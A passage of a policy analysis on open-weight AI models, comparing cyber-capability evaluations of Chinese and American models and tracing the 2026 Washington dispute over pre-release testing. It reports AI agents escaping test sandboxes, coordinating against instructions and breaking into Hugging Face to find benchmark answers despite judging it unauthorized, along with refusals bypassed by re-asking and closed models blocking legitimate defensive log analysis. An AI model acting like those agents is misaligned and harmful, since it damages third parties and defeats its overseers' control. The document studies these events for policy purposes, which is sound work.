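China's exemption resembles the American one and has the same practical basis, which is that neither government can recall published weights. The two governments differ over access to closed models. The Chinese draft covers deploying a restricted model overseas but doesn't cover foreigners' use of it through a website or app, while the Commerce Department's June letter treated such use as an export.

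The exemption protects models that are already public, so it doesn't cover a new model before its developer publishes it. If uploading the weights counts as exporting them, Beijing could use the simplified licence to examine each release. The effect on open releases would then depend largely on how easily it gave permission.

Before the draft came out, observers had been predicting for more than a year that Beijing would make its companies close their models. Others took a July 2026 speech in which Xi Jinping encouraged open source as proof that it wouldn't. Webster, writing in August, found both readings too simple, because the same speech called for AI to be secure and controllable. Chinese officials could have stopped the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 or Kimi K3 but didn't, so Webster infers that they did not consider those releases an unacceptable risk.

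Beijing had good reasons to allow open models. They have put Chinese technology into products around the world, attracted investors and talent to Chinese start-ups, and undercut expensive American competitors. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will lead Beijing to restrict them, since the state watches the Chinese internet closely and the largest models can need millions of dollars of hardware. A threat to China's own computer networks seems a more likely reason for a crackdown. Such a threat would give Beijing and Washington a shared interest in testing a model's hacking ability before its release. MacCarthy hopes for this kind of narrow, technical cooperation.

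## Kimi K3, the Hugging Face intrusion and the balance of attack and defence

By the time Beijing drafted its export controls in October 2026, British and American government testers had spent months measuring how well Chinese open-weight models could hack. The best ones were only a few months behind the leading closed models. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face's security team investigated with a Chinese open-weight model because closed models had refused to help. Some supporters of open weights took this as proof that open weights help defenders more than attackers.

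### How far behind the open models are

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared two open-weight models, Z.AI's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with closed models from the previous year. It chose them because they were the most likely to be the best open-weight models at hacking.

The first part of the study was a set of 70 short tasks, each requiring a particular skill, at four levels of difficulty. The easiest suited someone like a data analyst with no security training, and the hardest needed a specialist with ten years' experience. Models got five attempts at each task. In the second part, they had to attack simulated company networks without human help. The main network had about 20 computers, and completing the attack required 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Each model tried it ten times.

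| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model with similar results | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Simulated network | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| V4-Pro | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| V4-Pro | Simulated network | None (it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5) | More than 7 months |

AISI concluded that the best open-weight models trailed by four to seven months. In its internal tests through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

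The open-weight models were also cheaper. A full-length attempt on the network cost about $85 with either version of Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, so an attacker could run V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus attempt. On short tasks that Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 both always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 $6.12. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, and people who run the weights themselves will pay a different amount.

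AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks. A model that stalls halfway may lack the hacking skill for the next step, or it may have lost track of a long plan. The networks also had no defenders, and models were not penalised for setting off alarms. But AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. The models' safeguards barely affected the results. V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, and the testers got past this by asking again.

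### The joint test of Kimi K3

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 through its own service on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. AISI tested the model with the US government's AI testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and they published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July.

One test, ExploitBench, uses 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. The model has to develop an exploit, a way of using a flaw to attack a system, and scores more the further it gets. The other test uses the 32-step network from AISI's earlier study. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the ExploitBench scores to one decimal place.

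| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| Flaws that gave the model the most serious kind of control | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Average progress through the network | Step 11 | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |

K3 was therefore better at hacking than the other Chinese model but well behind the American ones. It completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models had completed it in six and seven. Ten attempts are too few to estimate the success rate reliably, and K3's true rate could easily be 2% or 35%. If it is 10%, someone who can try seven times has a slightly better than even chance of succeeding. On a real network, though, the first failed attempt might alert the defenders.

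UK AISI and CAISI also found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits or attack the network. They had switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure those models' full capabilities, so the table doesn't show what an ordinary customer can get. A criminal with a normal account at an American company has to get past its filters but would not face that obstacle with K3, so the practical difference between K3 and the American models is smaller than the difference in their scores.

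The assessment was preliminary. K3's hosting arrangements limited which tests the institutes could run, and the model's overall rating came from ExploitBench alone. The institutes published their findings four days before the deadline for releasing the weights, but neither could order Moonshot, a Chinese company, to wait. Moonshot went ahead with the release, TechInformed reports, so the assessment gave defenders some warning but did not change the decision to release the weights.

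*The Decoder* suggests that Moonshot's training methods may explain why K3 was weaker at hacking than at other tasks. A White House adviser had accused the company of distilling an Anthropic model. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on the answers would learn a lot about programming and little about attacks. This is only a hypothesis, but it fits two estimates from the research group Epoch AI. Open-weight models have been an average of four months behind in general ability since January 2026, while Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the gap in hacking at six to seven months.

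### Newer open-weight models

Barry's estimate was for GLM-5.3, which Z.AI released in August. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model can build complete exploits without human help, as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could in April. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests but never worked on the safeguarded Claude models. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which sells a competing closed model, but they acknowledge that GLM-5.3 can help defenders.

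Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and said it had removed hacking material from the training data so that the open release wouldn't push the limits of what freely available models can do. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results of the company's own test of exploiting real flaws. K3 solved 33.3% of the tasks, a version of K3.1 Pro trained with the hacking material solved 90.5%, and the released version solved 81%. Removing the material took away 9.5 points of a 57-point improvement. Moonshot deserves credit for trying, but this result supports the suspicion that hacking is too closely tied to ordinary programming for a developer to filter it out.

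In December, AISI tested K3.1 Pro on three new simulated networks with stronger security. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the model matched Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released about five months before Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network, where the testers had not planted a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that those two newer closed models solved it in every completed run.

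AISI thinks the gap has stayed roughly the same while open-weight models have become more capable. The size of the gap, which NTIA called the "policymaking runway", doesn't measure how dangerous open-weight models are. Open-weight models that stayed five months behind for three years would still become far better at attacking hospitals.

### What OpenAI's agents did

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of how well several of the company's models could hack, and that the company had relaxed the models' safeguards to see their full ability. An internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part.

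The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them. Agents stuck on these tasks began looking for the answers elsewhere. They used previously unknown flaws to get out of the isolated test environment and onto the internet. They also left each other notes in a shared software system, although OpenAI had meant them to work separately. They guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers and broke into its servers with passwords and keys that other people had exposed online, along with more previously unknown flaws. No person directed the attack. One agent wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized", but the agents carried on.

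Most of them already had the correct answers. They had read that the test also checked how a model reached its answer, and kept attacking Hugging Face to try to satisfy that check, which OpenAI's version of the test didn't include.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an attack that spread over a weekend and reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no sign that the attacker had altered the public models on its site. It detected and contained the intrusion, then announced it on 16 July, still without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI's alarm went off on 19 July, and its staff linked it to the intrusion the next day. Some employees had noticed agents reaching the internet in late May, but the people who handled a related outage in early July didn't realise what this meant.

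A release-based rule would not have applied here, because OpenAI had not published the model. A conduct-based rule would have been hard to apply, because criminal law usually requires a person who intended the act. A capability-based rule could have helped if its duties began during training and testing. If they began only when a developer offered a model to customers, the rule would not have covered the research model.

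Closed weights did make the response easier. OpenAI found the model, deactivated it and locked away the weights. OpenAI expects open-source models to reach similar abilities soon, and K3 had already behaved similarly on a smaller scale. According to Constantin, K3 escaped a test environment in August to look for a benchmark's answers online. When an open-weight model behaves like this, each person who runs it has to contain it, and many will have weaker security than OpenAI.

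### Why the defenders used a Chinese model

Hugging Face wanted to use AI models to reconstruct the intrusion from a log of more than 17,000 events. It first sent the material to leading commercial models, which *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. The log was full of real attack commands, and the providers' filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own hardware and finished in hours an analysis that it says would usually take days. Running the model locally also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving its network.

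Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Fortune (2026) that open models "let us do that work without asking anyone's permission" and are the fastest way to give every defender what attackers already have. The company's business depends on people sharing open models, so he has an interest in this conclusion. In its disclosure, the company was more cautious, writing that the episode is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

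GLM-5.2 was useful because it would read the logs, which more capable closed models refused to do. It had done no better on AISI's simulated network than a closed model from the previous November, but reading logs doesn't require exceptional hacking ability. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported a similar complaint from David Sacks, a White House adviser, who wrote that K3 had fixed 15 critical bugs that American models refused to work on.

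Defenders therefore need a model that is both capable and willing, and so do attackers. Different kinds of access provide this to different people:

| Kind of access | Defender who prepared in advance | Defender who didn't | Criminal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model with ordinary filters | Sometimes blocked | Sometimes blocked | Sometimes blocked |
| Closed model with verified access | Gets the strongest model | Sometimes blocked | Has to deceive the provider or steal an account |
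| Open-weight model | Gets a model some months behind | Gets the same model, given hardware or a host | Gets the same model |

The intrusion is good evidence that ordinary filters can hinder defenders. It is much weaker evidence that publishing weights helps defenders more than attackers, because it was one incident and the attacking agents gained nothing from open weights. They were closed models whose developer had relaxed their refusals.

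It also supports a narrower kind of openness than Delangue wants. GLM-5.2 was already public and good enough for the job. Hugging Face's experience is a reason to keep such models available, but it doesn't show that defenders need the weights of a model that can take over a well-protected network. The case for the next release depends on what it would let defenders do that they can't do already.

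### Verified access to closed models

After the intrusion, OpenAI (2026) added Hugging Face to its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which lets approved defenders use its models for security work. In April, Anthropic's Project Glasswing had similarly given selected organisations access to Mythos Preview before attackers had anything comparable. Fasano and colleagues report that the project found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. GLM-5.3 appeared about four months after the project began, so the defenders had a short head start.

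Verified access looks better than publication for finding flaws before an attack. Defenders get the strongest model, and the provider can monitor accounts and close any that criminals take over. Verified access is less dependable in an emergency. OpenAI gave Hugging Face access only after the attack, and a small hospital with no security staff may never apply. The investigator also has to send sensitive logs to another company.

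Defenders can also lose access to a model, as they did in June when the Commerce Department's order cut off even the organisations using Mythos 5 for defence, whereas a downloaded model would have kept working.

Hugging Face advises defenders to test a capable model and have it ready on their own systems before an incident. An organisation could keep an older open-weight model for this purpose and use a stronger closed model, under verified access, to look for flaws. Providers could help by approving hospitals and other essential services in advance and by keeping someone on call to lift mistaken blocks. Without measures like these, limits on open weights would leave some defenders without a model that will help them.

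### Software patches and vaccines

Delangue argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a safety non-profit, calls this overstated. He says in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

Delangue's argument works best for software that updates itself. Once a developer has fixed a flaw, it can send the update to every user at almost no cost, and attackers can no longer use the flaw against anyone who installs the update. The same AI model can find the flaw and help write the fix. If defenders search first and users update quickly, widely available models could make software safer.

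Users often don't update quickly enough. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested what GLM-5.3 could do between the publication of a fix and its arrival on people's computers. Mozilla publishes fixes for its Firefox browser before it ships them. GLM-5.3 used the published fixes to identify the flaws and produced working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox, using about $1,000 of computing. A victim would only have had to load a web page.

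Mozilla can respond by shipping fixes sooner, and Firefox can update itself. But a hospital may have scanners that run old software and cannot be changed without the manufacturer's approval. Widely available hacking models could therefore make browsers safer and hospitals less safe, so it is hard to say whether open weights favour attack or defence in cybersecurity as a whole.

Biology favours the attacker much more clearly than cybersecurity does, because nobody can patch a human body the way they patch software. Scientists published the genome of the virus that causes Covid-19 in January 2020, and Britain authorised its first Covid-19 vaccine that December. This was exceptionally fast, as a vaccine usually takes years, but most of the world's population still had to wait for a dose. A model that helped someone design a dangerous virus might also help researchers design the vaccine, but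 they would still have to test it on people, manufacture it and distribute it.

Biology also has fewer defenders who need the most dangerous knowledge than cybersecurity does. Every organisation with a computer has to defend it, while only a limited number of laboratories develop treatments for dangerous pathogens. A government could give those laboratories verified access to a closed model without shutting out many people who need it. Some defences, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, work before an outbreak, but they depend on suppliers taking part.

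In SaferAI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused none of the biology tasks, which had both peaceful and harmful uses. This doesn't show that the model could help anyone build a biological weapon. If tests did show that, a regulator would have good reason to restrict publication at a lower level of ability than in cybersecurity. A single threshold for "dangerous capability" wouldn't account for differences in how quickly people can recover from harm in each field.

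### What the record of misuse shows

The best-documented cases of hacking with AI involve closed models. In 2025 Anthropic reported a spying campaign in which AI did almost all the work. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by the consultancy Booz Allen, describes it as the first on a large scale. In another case, analysts obtained logs of more than 1,000 sessions in which an attacker used Claude and OpenAI's Codex, along with evidence of break-ins at at least 14 companies. *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* reports that Claude flagged nine policy violations across those sessions and Codex flagged one. The analysts themselves ran into several policy blocks while building a tool to study the logs.

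The attacker had repeatedly told the models that the work was an authorised security test, according to VPN Central's *Hackers Used Claude and Codex Agents in Real-World Exploitation*. Codex still refused some direct requests, including ones about live targets. Filters that check only what a user types can evidently block an honest investigator and help a criminal who lies convincingly. This is a strong argument for checking identities, and it means that nobody comparing open weights with closed models should assume that criminals can't use the closed ones.

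These cases don't show that criminals prefer closed models. A provider can search its own records for suspicious accounts, but it has no records of how people use a model they have downloaded. Investigators may learn what happened to the victim's computers without learning which model was involved. Hugging Face had a detailed log of the attack and still couldn't tell at first whether the attacker was using a closed or an open model.

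Suppose criminals carry out 100 attacks with closed models and 100 with downloaded ones. If investigators identify the model in 30 of the first group and three of the second, about 91% of the known cases will involve closed models, even though criminals used both equally. The real identification rates are unknown, so the public record isn't a reliable way to compare how often criminals use each kind.

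There is better evidence about the tools used to make child abuse imagery than about those used for hacking, because offenders share the images and analysts can examine them. The *International AI Safety Report* identified modified open-weight models as the most common tools for making such imagery. That is a good reason to suspect that criminals use open-weight models in other fields too, but it doesn't show how often they use them for hacking.

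Some evidence also supports people who think the danger is exaggerated. Sanabria (2026), in *There’s now a Cyber Weapon Index*, accepts that attackers use AI for fraudulent emails, copied websites and parts of some break-ins, but sees little evidence that they commonly use it to discover new flaws, and old flaws still work well enough. Epoch AI notes a similar argument from sceptics, who point out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several hacking tests and was released to the public without catastrophe.

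However, GPT-5.5 is a closed model with safeguards, so its quiet release is weak evidence of what would happen if people could download an equally capable model. Sanabria also expects criminals to adopt AI quickly once it can do the whole job. A regulator that waits for many confirmed attacks with open-weight models could wait a long time even if such attacks were common. It would do better to rely on tests of what the models can do, and to require companies that suffer serious attacks to preserve and report any evidence of which model the attacker used.

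## The 2026 dispute in Washington over restricting open models

While British and American testers were assessing what Kimi K3 could do, officials in Washington were arguing about whether to let Americans use it. The argument grew out of a June 2026 executive order on testing and was still going in December. Those involved disagreed mainly about whether developers should have to submit their most capable models for testing before release, and whether that requirement should cover open-weight models. Hardly any of them wanted a general ban on open weights.

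### The June order and Kimi K3

In April 2026 Anthropic limited the release of Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, which alarmed officials, according to NPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). On 2 June President Trump signed an order asking developers to let the government examine their most advanced models before release. He had declined to sign an earlier version in May, Newsday reports. The signed order gave the government up to 30 days for each review, down from 90 in the earlier version, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026).

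Participation in testing was voluntary. The order stated that its testing section did not authorise compulsory licensing or "preclearance" of new models, so compulsory tests would need an act of Congress. Ten days later the Commerce Department used export law against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which gave developers reason to wonder how voluntary the testing would be.

Anthropic wanted Congress to go further, and on 10 June it proposed mandatory independent tests for models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP and giving the government power to delay or block dangerous releases, according to Quartz (2026). The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control and the automation of AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

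Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on 16 July, came close to the best American models on general benchmarks at a much lower price. Four days later Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that the administration might ban the most advanced Chinese models, and that some officials had previously tried to impose de facto bans. Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House science office, accused Moonshot of running a platform for large-scale distillation of American models, according to Lawfare. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and a place on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that Americans need a licence to supply.

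Sanctions for distillation would regulate conduct, because they would punish a company for how it got its model's abilities. A ban on Chinese models would instead depend on the developer's nationality, which is a poor guide to danger because an extortionist can do as much harm with an American model as with an equally capable Chinese one.

Listing Moonshot would probably also have done little about K3. The list mainly restricts what Americans supply to a company, and people who have downloaded a company's weights don't need to supply it with anything. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) describes a listing as effectively cutting off American access without a licence, but Zhipu, which trades abroad as Z.AI, was already on the list when Hugging Face ran Zhipu's GLM-5.2 model in July.

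### The industry letter

On 24 July Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Hugging Face and 21 other organisations published a joint letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Nvidia, 2026). It doesn't mention China. By 3 August more than 270 organisations had signed it, according to Microsoft's copy (Microsoft, 2026). One of them was Runway, which had deleted Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face two years earlier.

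The letter's economic argument is that open weights let a start-up or university build on an advanced model without training one or paying top prices for every task. The signatories also argued that open weights create competition among developers and among the companies that supply chips, cloud services and applications. Customers, they said, can keep their data on their own machines and avoid depending on a single supplier. They asked the government to give researchers and start-ups more computing power, pay for shared datasets and evaluation tools, avoid "premature restrictions", and not treat all distillation as theft.

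The letter concedes that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". It accepts that developers lose control of weights once they release them, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But it opposes a ban, arguing that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need comparable models, and that outsiders can examine an open model, find its weaknesses and develop safeguards. It adds that closed models can also fail or be breached without outsiders knowing, and that if everyone relied on a few of them, one failure would affect many people.

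These are good reasons not to ban open weights altogether, but a ban had little support. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* says that nobody in Washington was pushing for one and that the debate was about Chinese models. The letter gives fewer reasons to oppose a narrower rule, such as compulsory tests for the most capable models. It praises evaluation and adversarial testing but doesn't say whether the law should require them or whether a bad result should stop a release.

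The letter's signatories ask for protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". If a test can demonstrate a harm, their position is close to Anthropic's. If they mean harm that has already happened, the protections would come too late for weights that nobody can recall, a problem they acknowledge in the letter.

The comparison with open-source software has the same weakness. Users of an open-source program can install a corrected version, but someone using an open model for extortion will keep the old one.

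### Anthropic's reply

OpenAI and Google signed the letter over the weekend after it appeared. Anthropic did not, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why in a company post on 27 July. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about criminals, because criminals are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

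Amodei most feared that an authoritarian government would build more powerful models than the United States and use them for military dominance or repression. Such a government might train its best model in secret, so rules about publication would be irrelevant. Amodei proposed denying it advanced chips and acting against industrial-scale distillation.

Amodei's second fear was misuse of powerful models and failures of alignment, meaning models that pursue aims their developers didn't intend. Amodei accepted that open weights might well carry more of these risks than closed ones, because developers can't monitor or withdraw them. Amodei proposed compulsory testing before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, with less capable models from start-ups and universities exempt, and argued that test results rather than an assumption about openness should determine whether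 a particular open model was too dangerous. Amodei admitted that the tests would have to be global to be effective, and thought China might cooperate on biological weapons out of self-interest.

Amodei agreed with the letter about access, competition and customers' control. But he rejected its claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He feared that broad access would help attackers more in biology, where a defence can take years to produce.

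This slightly overstates the letter. The signatories wrote only that openness "may be" one of the most important paths to safety. They did state without qualification that open models broaden defensive capability, but they didn't compare that benefit with what attackers gain.

Anthropic's June proposal would have let the government block an individual release, open or closed, although Anthropic hadn't asked for a ban on open weights as a category. A company planning to publish a very capable model would worry more about the government's power to block the release than about whether anyone called it a ban.

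### Permission before publication

Others think the law should require developers to get permission before publishing a model. David Evan Harris, a former Meta researcher who teaches at the University of California, Berkeley, argued in IEEE Spectrum in January 2024 that governments should pause releases of powerful open models until developers met safety requirements. He also wanted governments to license AI systems above a capability threshold.

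The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley non-profit, expects superintelligent AI built with anything like present methods to cause human extinction. It wants governments to agree on a halt and build the means to enforce it, which it compares to an off switch. Open weights make a halt much harder to enforce. OpenAI could deactivate the research model that broke into Hugging Face, but nobody could switch off every copy of a published model or stop people from building something more dangerous from it.

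A person can accept the argument for permission without sharing MIRI's view of superintelligence. Suppose two equally capable models, one open and one closed, pass the same test, and there is a 5% chance that the test missed a serious hacking ability. If it did, criminals will cause $20 million of damage a month. The closed model's developer notices after two months and cuts off their access. The open model stays useful to criminals for two years, until defenders have repaired most of the flaws it can exploit.

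- Closed model: 5% × 2 months × $20 million = $2 million of expected damage
- Open model: 5% × 24 months × $20 million = $24 million of expected damage

With the same test result, the expected damage is therefore twelve times as high when the weights are public. To reduce it to the closed model's level, the chance of missing a danger in the open model would have to fall from 5% to about 0.4%, and no existing test is close to that reliable. This is a strong objection to treating both models identically, as "test open and closed alike" might suggest.

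Tiered access is one way to reduce the uncertainty. Toh and Jain propose several levels of access between closed and fully open, and the staged releases that Tse and colleagues recommend would work similarly. At each stage, the developer and the government could find problems while they can still stop the release. Defenders had little time to act on what testers found in the eleven days between K3's launch and the promised date for its weights. A law could require six months of supervised access for models above a capability threshold, followed by a decision about publication.

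Supervised access wouldn't replace a test of a maliciously fine-tuned copy, because customers of a service can't modify a model in all the ways that people can modify downloaded weights. Open-weight models also take about six months to catch up with closed ones in hacking, so an American developer might finish its six-month waiting period just as a Chinese company published an equivalent model.

Requiring permission to publish every open-weight model would be hard to defend, since most pose little danger and an agency would spend most of its time approving them. Harris's proposal avoids this by licensing only systems above a threshold. The example also supports a threshold, because if a model's worst possible misuse would cost $10,000 a month, releasing it openly would cause expected damage of only $12,000 over two years, probably less than the cost of the review.

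### Competition, power and self-reliance

A permission system could leave the most capable models with a few companies. *Axios* warned in July that a ban on advanced Chinese models could secure the dominance of OpenAI and Anthropic. Customers would then have less bargaining power over prices and terms. Researchers would lose open-weight models, which they can modify and study more freely than closed ones. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a technology adviser in the Biden White House, said in Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* that losing all the Chinese models would be a "big problem" for research.

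Open weights distribute power less widely than the phrase "anyone can download" implies. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026). Even at half a byte each, the parameters take up 1.4 terabytes, so running K3 requires at least 18 data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Most people will rent those chips or pay a host, but they can choose among many hosts, and no single developer can raise the price or cut everyone off.

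Power can also become dangerously concentrated in the government that grants permission. An official could delay a release to help a favoured company or punish a critical one. The June order against Anthropic's models is a warning of this risk and another reason for any licensing law to include deadlines and judicial review.

The June order also gave other countries a reason to be self-reliant, because it cut off foreign users of Fable 5 but could not have stopped them from using a downloaded model. American companies have the same reason to want models that no supplier can withdraw. Lawful users therefore benefit when weights can't be recalled, though this is also a danger.

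American politicians worry about dependence on China, and restrictions on American open-weight models could increase that dependence. Nvidia's open Nemotron 3 Ultra, released in June, scored 47.7 on an index of general ability, against 53.9 for Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (2026). If American developers had to stop publishing model weights, businesses that wanted to run their own models would have even more reason to choose Chinese ones.

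These arguments are strongest for models that do ordinary work well. A company that wants a cheap model to answer customers doesn't need one that can break into a defended network. But developers may not be able to make a model good at ordinary work without also making it good at hacking, as Moonshot's attempt to filter Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data suggested. As long as they can't, strict limits on dangerous models will also take some useful ones off the market.

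### The August exemption

The administration finished its testing framework on 3 August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026), and showed it to leading AI companies the next day. It still hadn't published the text by 10 September, CBS News (2026) reported. Most of what the public knows about the framework comes from people who spoke anonymously to reporters.

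Under the framework, developers voluntarily submit closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability, while open-weight models are exempt (Ramkumar, 2026, *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*). The government keeps submitted models in high-security environments and logs who uses them, and even the developer's own staff may have limited access (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*). The June order lets the director of the National Security Agency decide which models qualify and allows the selection process to be classified.

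The White House framework's exemption for open-weight models is a release-based rule that relieves the publisher of a duty. If two American companies finished equally capable models on the same day, one open and one closed, the government would ask to test only the closed one, which its developer could still switch off. The EU also exempts some open-weight models from duties, but not those capable enough to pose systemic risk. The White House framework covers only the most capable models, so its exemption applies to roughly the models that the EU's excludes.

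The administration had several reasons for the exemption:

- **Capability.** Open models did not yet match the best closed ones, as Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, noted.
- **The race with China.** Dahlkamp and colleagues describe an administration trying to limit security risks without regulating so heavily that Beijing wins. A month's delay would also hurt a small developer more than a large one.
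- **Industry pressure.** MacCarthy attributes the exemption partly to a campaign by Nvidia and the newly formed Little Tech Association.

Even if open models are behind the state of the art, that doesn't justify a separate exemption, because the capability threshold already leaves them out, as it does weaker closed models. The exemption changes the outcome only when an open-weight model reaches the threshold, and by then that model is no longer behind. Defenders of the exemption could reply that the government will usually have tested a closed model with similar abilities several months earlier. Officials would then know what abilities to expect, but not whether a particular set of weights had a dangerous ability once someone had fine-tuned it.

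Exempt open-weight models might face review later if their capabilities jumped, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed by Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency. The government would need to spot the jump before the developer published the weights.

MacCarthy thinks banning open models would be a terrible idea, but that the administration is wrong to treat this as a reason to excuse them from safety reviews. MacCarthy cites a cybersecurity test of Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1. The model reached the internet because an outside testing company had misconfigured the test environment, and it then altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy says it makes no sense to excuse that version from the testing its closed predecessor should have, just because people will be able to download it.

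The principle is right, though the example is imperfect. According to Ramkumar, Meta might not have had to submit its closed models either, because they might not count as state of the art. Both versions of Muse Spark could therefore have escaped review, the closed one because of the threshold and the open one because of the exemption.

Some open-weight developers also dislike the exemption. Nolan reports that they don't know whether they are allowed to submit their models, and fear that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have government approval. Letting them volunteer would solve that problem but not the one MacCarthy raises, because a company that expects a bad result won't volunteer.

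### Commercial interests and regulatory capture

David Sacks, a technology investor who advises the White House, has accused Anthropic of using safety concerns to protect its business. This is a charge of regulatory capture, which happens when companies shape the rules to their own advantage. Every side of the dispute has money at stake:

| Party | What it asked for | How it could benefit |
|---|---|---|
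| Nvidia | No premature limits on open weights | More companies run their own models and buy its chips |
| Microsoft and other cloud companies | The same | Customers rent hardware to run open models |
| Meta, Mistral and Reflection | The same | They can keep publishing their own models |
| Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator | The same | The start-ups they invest in get cheaper models |
| OpenAI and Google | The same, though they signed late | They sell closed models and also publish open ones |
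| Anthropic | Compulsory tests, chip controls and action against distillation | Competitors publish later, and Chinese developers find it harder to catch up |

Nvidia has a commercial interest in open models. Shepard (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi*, says that wider use of AI would increase its chip sales. *Tom's Hardware* adds that the smaller clouds and private data centres that run open models, unlike Google and Amazon, don't design their own chips. OpenAI signed the letter but also warned policymakers about powerful open models and about distillation.

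Anthropic would benefit if its proposals slowed its competitors. Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* calls the company's position defensible in principle, but notes that it is one a well-funded developer can bear. But the tests would also apply to Anthropic's own models, which could be blocked too. According to *Axios*, Anthropic also backed a Massachusetts bill that would require independent tests every six months and let the state sue companies that broke the rules, while OpenAI backed a version without those provisions. Anthropic would have had little reason to support the stricter bill if it only wanted to burden open-weight rivals.

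The exemption could also be a form of capture, if MacCarthy is right about the campaign behind it. People's motives are not evidence of whether a model can attack a hospital, but they are a reason to have the tests run by someone with no stake in the result and to publish the rules. In August the government showed its framework only to a group of leading companies. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which had opposed SB 1047, called this a "de facto licensing regime". Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for stronger AI rules, also objected to the secrecy.

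### Whether compulsory tests would be a ban

Sacks's second objection doesn't depend on Anthropic's motives. In Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026), he compares a testing agency to the Department of Motor Vehicles, the American office notorious for its queues, and predicts that models would wait for approval while China carried on without such limits. Tests could prevent open releases by delaying them, by costing too much or by setting a standard that models can't meet.

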